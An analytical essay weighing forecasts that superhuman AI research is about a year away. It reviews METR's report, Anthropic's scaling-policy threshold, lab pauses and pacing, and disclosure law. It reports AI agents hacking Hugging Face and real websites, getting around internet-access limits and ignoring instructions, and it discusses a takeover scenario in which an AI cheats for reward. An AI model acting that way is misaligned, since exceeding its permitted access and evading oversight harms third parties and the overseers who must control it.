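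The other development was METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's safety committee may give him private information, but the reasons he gives are public results and a report about a different lab. So his forecast is best treated as an expert's reading of evidence others also have. Zvi Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress, thinks the report's content was predictable from published trends and lab employees' comments.

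Mowshowitz also questions part of Christiano's argument about takeover. Christiano imagines a much stronger AI cheating on its tasks, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and then seizing wider control to protect its score. Mowshowitz replies that the AI might stop once it had its reward, or that people might notice in time. Someone can agree with Christiano about how soon superintelligence could arrive and still reject his estimate of takeover risk.

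### What the speakers stood to gain or lose

Two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

METR's report didn't obviously help Anthropic's share sale, although news of rapid progress may have appealed to investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October but were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion by early November, after a briefing on its finances and a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. METR published its report on the day of the fall, but The Paypers doesn't connect the two, and investors were also worried about an AI bubble.

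Anthropic's seven founders sold just over 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. That was little more than 1% of their stake, which is worth roughly $150 billion. People who expected their company to build human-level AI soon might well keep nearly all their shares, but so do many founders who expect only ordinary growth, so the small sale is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders expect. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could advance faster than the means of overseeing it. That is weak evidence too, because companies list every serious risk to protect themselves against later lawsuits.

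OpenAI was also raising money. It told investors in October that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers. The $70 billion that Axios reported in September may therefore have been a projection. Forecasts made to investors about AI's abilities can be repeated as fact in the same way.

Competition gives companies other reasons to sound alarmed. Wang praised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for calling on labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI with AI. That policy would probably hurt Meta less than Anthropic, because Meta has an enormous consumer business. The statistician Will Fithian, whose work on time horizons appears above, agreed with much of Wang's post but pointed out that it doesn't commit Meta to slowing down. Common Dreams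 quotes both Fithian and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming at all and thinks the danger lies in the people who control AI.

Others have given up more to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. The company went public two months later, which made leaving expensive.

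One such resignation is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a large company has many people who might resign. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of quitting with a warning in the last year before human-level AI and a 0.1% chance in any other year. A warning from one researcher chosen in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 10. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 quits is almost 100% in the final year and 63% in an ordinary one, so the ratio for at least one resignation is only 1.6. The number of resignations is more informative, since on average ten researchers would quit in the final year and one in an ordinary year. Coxon's warning was also about extinction, not how soon human-level AI will arrive.

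People now risk less socially by raising the alarm about AI. Lichtenberg reports that Wang's post drew more than 8 million views in half a day, and a chief AI officer at one of the world's largest companies could publish it without losing his job. With so little risk, more people will express alarm whether or not human-level AI is close. People who work on AI safety may now find it harder to sound calm.

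### Friends reading the same report

The people most alarmed about AI are not independent of each other. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world in which, for example, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married. Cotra works at METR, Christiano relies partly on METR's report, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they mean there are far fewer independent opinions than people expressing them.

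One speaker's opinion can also influence another's. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that recent events had already persuaded him that enormous changes could be months away, and that Christiano's interview pushed him further.

Mother Jones finds that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects superintelligence in 2027, which is still at the early end of predictions.

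*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's 20%, spread evenly over the 25 months to the start of 2029, comes to about 10% for the first year. Both thought the situation called for a serious plan and that the gap between their estimates wasn't very important for deciding what to do.

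### The slower panels

Large surveys give much later dates, and the table lists their medians. The last column shows the yearly chance of arrival if the chance by the median date is spread evenly over the years, as in the earlier table of base rates.

| Panel | Milestone | Median | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 | 2% |
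| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | 2% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 4% |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Turing test, robotics and other tests | October 2032 | 11% |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | A short list of tests | August 2028 | 28% |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts thought 80% likely. Accounting for that lowers their chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%. The table makes the same correction for the superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the Metaculus dates are from July. None of these forecasts takes METR's November report into account.

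Differences in definition explain much of the spread, since the two Metaculus questions alone are four years apart. A forecaster can also have a late median and still think a very early arrival quite possible. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If the probability before then were spread evenly, about 10% would fall before the start of 2029. He gives about 20% by then to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert. Full automation is a harder milestone, but that explains only some of the gap.

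Subtracting one survey date from another is a poor way to estimate how long the world would have between an automated lab and AI that can do every job. Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that AI would probably automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and outperform people at any job around 2033, but he expected the second step to follow the first within about a year. His median dates are further apart because they account for futures in which neither step comes soon.

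### Who has been too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts by company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters and the public with what happened over the eighteen months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

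| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
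| Work tasks done with AI | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed the result when Todd wrote, but he counts hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

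Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, and he gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to think of benchmark gains as added percentage points, but a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same rate of progress would next take the score to 8%.

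Other records support him, though less strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risk underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median survey forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their one clear failure was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Experts may already have corrected some of their earlier caution by the time of this survey.

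Todd's list is also mostly things that labs deliberately improve, such as test scores and sales. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Several of the misses share one cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to many separate ones.

Even after correcting for the panels' underestimates of AI progress, their forecasts don't put human-level AI within a year. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved in 2030, at least 52 months later, but it took 13 months. He was off by at least a factor of four, the largest error in his formal forecasts. If the institute's experts are wrong about AGI by a factor of four, the 24 years from their survey to 2050 become six, which gives a median of 2032. For the median to be one year away, they would have to be wrong by a factor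 of 24.

Company leaders' track record suggests a similar correction to their own forecasts. By Todd's rule, something a leader promises in six months may take up to eighteen. That could mean adding up to twelve months to a forecast or multiplying it by up to three, so a claim that human-level AI is one year away would become one to two years or one to three. Even these ranges may be too short, because the rule comes from short-term predictions about products and test scores, which are much easier to judge than whether AI can match people at everything.

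### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Executives repeatedly promised that driverless cars would soon be everywhere, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, eventually gave up. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but that didn't happen across the industry in that time.

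These predictions were picked because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail, and are more useful for showing where they go wrong. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but a radiologist also decides what to examine, discusses cases with other doctors and takes responsibility for the result. Cars drove themselves well in ordinary traffic years before they could handle rare situations safely enough to do without a person.

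A lab trying to automate its own research has fewer of these problems. It can let an AI researcher fail nine times and keep the tenth result, which no hospital or taxi company can do, and it doesn't need a regulator's permission to start. The old failures are therefore weak evidence against a SAR within a year. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI will match skilled people in every office occupation by then, because in many of those jobs, as in radiology, mistakes must be rare and someone must be accountable for them. Similarly, Hinton was wrong in 2016 when he predicted that AI would replace a whole profession, but his warning to Congress ten years later doesn't depend on AI doing that.

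## What AI labs have promised and how they have acted

Lab employees would probably be the first to learn that human-level AI was a year away, and their employers would decide how to respond. Several labs have safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, that set out in advance which safeguards they require at stated levels of AI capability. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's policy faced the most direct test that year, because one of its thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress, which METR measured.

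### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of reaching the threshold for automated research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. This is close to the standard for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but a SAR must be preferable to the best human researchers, not just to one company's staff.

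The second way is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice the previous rate. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one, which takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. If a lab triples its computing power in an ordinary year and also triples what it gets out of each unit, its overall gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would gain 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

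The new rate has to be at least double both the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect if AI weren't helping. METR's central estimates put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the old one, slightly short of the first requirement. They imply that the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one without the added help from AI. The current pace is only 1.6 times that, well short of the second requirement. The true ratios are probably somewhat higher, since METR's baseline period already included some help from AI.

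The words "or expect" therefore matter. Doubling a pace of 1.2 means reaching about 2.4. If AI's contribution doubled every ten months and nothing else changed, Anthropic would reach that pace in about seven months. If it doubled every five months, Anthropic would take less than four. Anyone who thinks the acceleration will continue should already expect Anthropic to reach the threshold in 2027, even if it hadn't done so by November 2026.

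### How Anthropic came to declare it met

As the year went on, Anthropic found it harder to rule out having crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies the model). METR published its higher figure six weeks later. Ajeya Cotra then wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

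Anthropic reached a similar conclusion within days and put it in the paperwork for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

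A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The card also said the model didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. As Zinner points out, the two documents are compatible, because the card concerns a single model while the other document concerns the direction of the whole company.

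Cotra's reading was therefore right about the outcome, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's reason. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic also removed forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's report. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish new safety measures and an analysis of where it stood against its thresholds. Such an analysis would have to include some of the forecasts to be convincing.

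The news came out in a prospectus, and two days later Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have made Anthropic disclose this sooner than its safety policy would have. That policy requires a risk report only every three to six months, so a lab with the same policy but no shares to sell could have waited for its next report.

### What follows from crossing it

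Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It argues that if a careful lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models.

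GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists what Anthropic still promises unconditionally. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. The table compares those plans with what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plans | Its recommendation for every frontier lab |
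|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal or misuse models | Finish ambitious security projects; find flaws in its safeguards better than paid outside testers do | Make a strong case that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, could do much more catastrophic harm |
| Insiders misuse models | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Make the same case for staff with full access, including the chief executive |
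| Models have dangerous goals | Test models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | Make a strong case that they don't, allowing for AI having tampered with the evidence |

Anthropic could do everything in the middle column and still be unable to make the arguments in the last column. For example, it might build excellent logs and learn from them that its security wouldn't stop a determined state.

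Anthropic has made progress on its own list of goals, launching the security projects by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's (2026) archive of former goals, records that it finished the work on finding flaws in October, almost three months early. But that goal covered only the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and such weapons are a small part of what could go wrong with automated research.

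Logging may be harder. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in one set of tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real websites. Anthropic had kept enough information to discover the problem, but it didn't review the records until after OpenAI's incident.

Under the policy's firmest new duty, if a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on it, at least one independent reviewer must see the full report, apart from anything the law requires Anthropic to withhold. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic will also ask for public comments within 30 days. The duty would partly fix the weakness in METR's assessment, where only one outside reader saw the best evidence. But it applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and when Anthropic said in November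 that the threshold had been met, it didn't name any such model.

Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained those risks. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

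Both promises require good evidence about other labs, which keep their best models and much of their security work secret. If Anthropic doesn't know how far along OpenAI is, neither promise applies. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its executives at a time when delay would be most expensive.

### Rules that change along the way

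Mowshowitz still takes labs' safety frameworks seriously, but he no longer expects labs to follow them to the letter. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the lab to rewrite the threshold or otherwise get around it. He would also expect a lab to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. He would rather labs kept to their thresholds even when this looked silly, because he thinks people rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't count.

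Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated research give him some support. In April, it clarified that the threshold required a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, which staff surveys suggested had already more than doubled. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic explained that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no reason to expect that. The explanation is reasonable, but both changes made the threshold harder to reach.

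However, in November Anthropic declared the stricter version met, though it could have used METR's figure of 1.9 as an excuse to wait. That is evidence against the most cynical view of its conduct. The evidence would be stronger if the declaration had required a sacrifice, but Anthropic had already given up the commitment that would have required one.

### Pauses in 2026

Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's main pauses between August and September. Anthropic announced a partial pause in August and a second set of measures on 30 November, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

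| Announced or reported | Lab | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Stopped outside cybersecurity tests; paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests |
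| About 25 September | OpenAI | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its instructions in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; paused general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Anthropic |

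In each of the first four rows, a model did something alarming, in the real world or in a test, and the lab stopped some of its work while it improved its controls. None of the four is an example of a lab stopping because it expected human-level AI to arrive soon. An incident is easier to act on than a forecast, because engineers can see what went wrong, fix it and decide when to resume. Someone who forecasts a SAR in twelve months can't say what fix would make it safe to continue.

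Anthropic's measures in November fit this pattern less neatly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to strengthen security and improve the next model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its makers intend. Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied. The timing suggests a response to METR's report, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October and had described it as protection against theft of the model. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay before METR published anything, although its staff knew most of what METR would find.

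Labs also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive first called for a slowdown. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a day before it declared its threshold met. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research there, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

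Pausing releases does little to postpone human-level AI. Anthropic used Model 2, the strongest model in its August risk report, only internally and never meant to sell it. A lab that stops releasing new models can keep using them for research, perhaps with more chips available, while the public sees less of what AI can do. Of the measures in the table, only those that delayed training or research could have changed the date of a SAR.

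### What pacing has meant in practice

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

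OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to the Indian Express. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The evaluators are the most concrete result so far. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks labs have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Mother Jones adds that the companies still decide how much access to give, so evaluators have no right to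 stay if a company finds them a nuisance.

In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was doing without one. Besides the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

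One of the experiments targets recursive self-improvement. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model more capable than any before it, the company now waits 14 days before letting researchers use it to improve later models. Safety and security work with the new model can start at once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

How much the wait slows a lab depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the old model lets them make progress at speed a and the new one at speed b, a wait of w days costs

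delay = w × (1 − a / b)

| Research speed with old and new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 and 2 | 2 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| 2 and 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 and 10 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

At roughly Anthropic's current pace, a 14-day wait would delay each model by about two days, which is hardly a slowdown. The wait would matter more if each new model made research several times faster. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is fair in that the wait has the most effect when the feedback loop is strongest.

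Fourteen days is still very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when one ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that slowing to 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He assumes that self-improvement might take six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months. The longer waits might give people time to study each model and argue about what to do, whereas 14 days might not be enough to finish testing it.

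### Why a lab might hurry

The closer a lab thinks it is to automating its research, the more a small lead matters to it. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and automated researchers would allow either lab to work five times as fast as today. In the three months before its rival has them too, the leader makes fifteen months of progress at today's pace. If human-level AI were ten years away, a three-month lead now would hardly matter.

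Researchers and investors are already turning to AI that improves itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. The company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

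A lab can want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to do so alone. Suppose two labs both put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if they race, 15% if one slows down and 5% if both do. Slowing down alone would mean giving up the lead to cut the risk by five percentage points, whereas slowing down together would cut it by fifteen. Each lab may sincerely prefer that both slow down, but keep racing because it can't be sure the other will.

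OpenAI's Charter has a clause meant to prevent such a race. Under it, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and assist it instead. Unlike the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, this condition depends on a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would come to 56% over two years if the second year were as likely as the first. But that is the chance that anyone succeeds. Divided equally among three labs, it gives each less than 20%, far below the clause's threshold. The clause would therefore not apply to anyone in a close race, when it would do the most good.

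### Why it might stay quiet, or speak

A lab that learned human-level AI was a year away would also have to decide whom to tell. An announcement might make competitors work harder, show them which methods to copy and bring in regulators. The lab could avoid this without lying by keeping its best model to itself. Anthropic's Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capabilities index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders who saw only a lab's general scores could therefore miss a large improvement in the skill that matters most for a SAR.

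Labs also have reasons to disclose, such as the threat of shareholder lawsuits. Evidence that AI is moving dangerously fast also helps a lab that wants a law restraining both itself and its competitors. Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that Anthropic missed its own schedule by six weeks, presented the delay as restraint and then asked Congress to make its rivals wait too. Outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one, and a lab with a genuine safety concern would ask for the same law.

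Anthropic in November 2026 is the closest example so far of a lab that has concluded its research is about to speed up dramatically. It told investors before making any wider announcement, withheld the forecasts, went ahead with its share sale nine days later, and delayed training its next model by some weeks. Another lab in the same position would probably do no more, since few of Anthropic's competitors have been as vocal about the danger. An incident that frightened the staff could change that quickly, as the events at OpenAI in August and September suggest.

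### Whether voluntary restraint can hold

Amodei thinks competition can also make labs safer, in what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is believable because top researchers are scarce, and OpenAI did match the promise on evaluators soon after Anthropic made it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence other labs, which also pushes them to go faster.

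Labs have sometimes given up a good deal by showing restraint. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. He also calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it.

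Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced it, after falling below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but a sharp fall would have made other labs less willing to follow Anthropic's example.

Competition from China is probably the tightest limit on how long American labs can delay new models. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every new generation of models were delayed by the full 90 days, American labs would lose that lead in two to four generations. Partly for this reason, he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain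 how he would find that out.

In June, Anthropic said that a general slowdown would require all the leading labs to take part, each with a credible way to show that it was complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's loose model was the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Embedded evaluators with access to a lab's internal records could supply part of the proof by checking whether its researchers had used a new model during the waiting period and whether a delayed training run had begun. They would need that access at every leading lab, including any that had never asked for a slowdown.

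## What governments can do and how they have acted

Anthropic voluntarily let METR study its research. No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required the company to tell a government how much AI was speeding up its work. A government trying to judge whether human-level AI was a year away would have to piece the answer together from safety reports, its own tests and whatever labs chose to share.

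### What labs have to report

California, New York and the EU have all passed disclosure laws that apply to frontier labs.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Models used only inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Partly covered, through regular summaries of risk assessments |
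| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Modelled on California's rules |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce the risks they pose and report serious incidents | Mostly not covered |

None of these laws requires labs to report their research speed. California's comes closest, because large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their models internally. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by its possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a lab's research became four times as fast and its staff saw no such danger, the lab could leave the speed-up out of its summary.

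California gives labs' promises some legal force. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so the state could fine Anthropic for ignoring its threshold for automated research. The law also gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a lab that promises less has less to comply with. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the $65 billion a year reported in the summer. The EU can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which at that revenue would be almost $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

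The summaries may also arrive late. California expects them every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so a single summary could cover most of the period when its research changed.

The EU's rules have a bigger gap because they apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A lab could use a model for its own research in San Francisco for a year without selling it to anyone in Europe. The EU postponed some of its AI rules in July 2026, but those rules covered high-risk uses, such as hiring, rather than the most capable models.

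The authorities might get a warning sooner from an employee than from a scheduled report. California's law forbids labs to punish certain staff for reporting catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A researcher who works on improving models would be among the first to notice that the work has sped up, but may have to rely on more general employment law.

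Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and a broad coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for federal rules that would close some of these gaps. They want the government to set binding safety standards, and independent auditors to examine models before labs deploy them, even internally. They also want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Audits before internal use would bring unreleased models to the government's attention, but labs would need a separate duty to disclose how quickly one model follows another. The fourteen metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues could serve as a starting point.

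### Testers who need an invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known government body that tests frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that since 2023 AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and depends on the labs' goodwill.

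That goodwill has limits. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asked about this in the House of Commons, said that AI could both threaten national security and help protect it, which didn't answer the question of access. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had noted that a few companies in the United States and China develop most advanced AI, and that the terms on which Britain could use it were unclear. This makes it hard for Britain to threaten a lab that refuses to cooperate.

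The United States has the labs but spends much less than Britain on testing. Its equivalent of the British institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Powers that could work within months

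A new law could take most of a year, so a government that believed the one-year claim would first have to use the powers it already had. In the United States, the fastest way to get the missing data is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry and make companies give priority to contracts needed for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make labs report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to carry this out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He or a successor could issue a new one that also covered research speed, though Congress has to keep renewing the act's main powers and a lab might challenge the new order in court.

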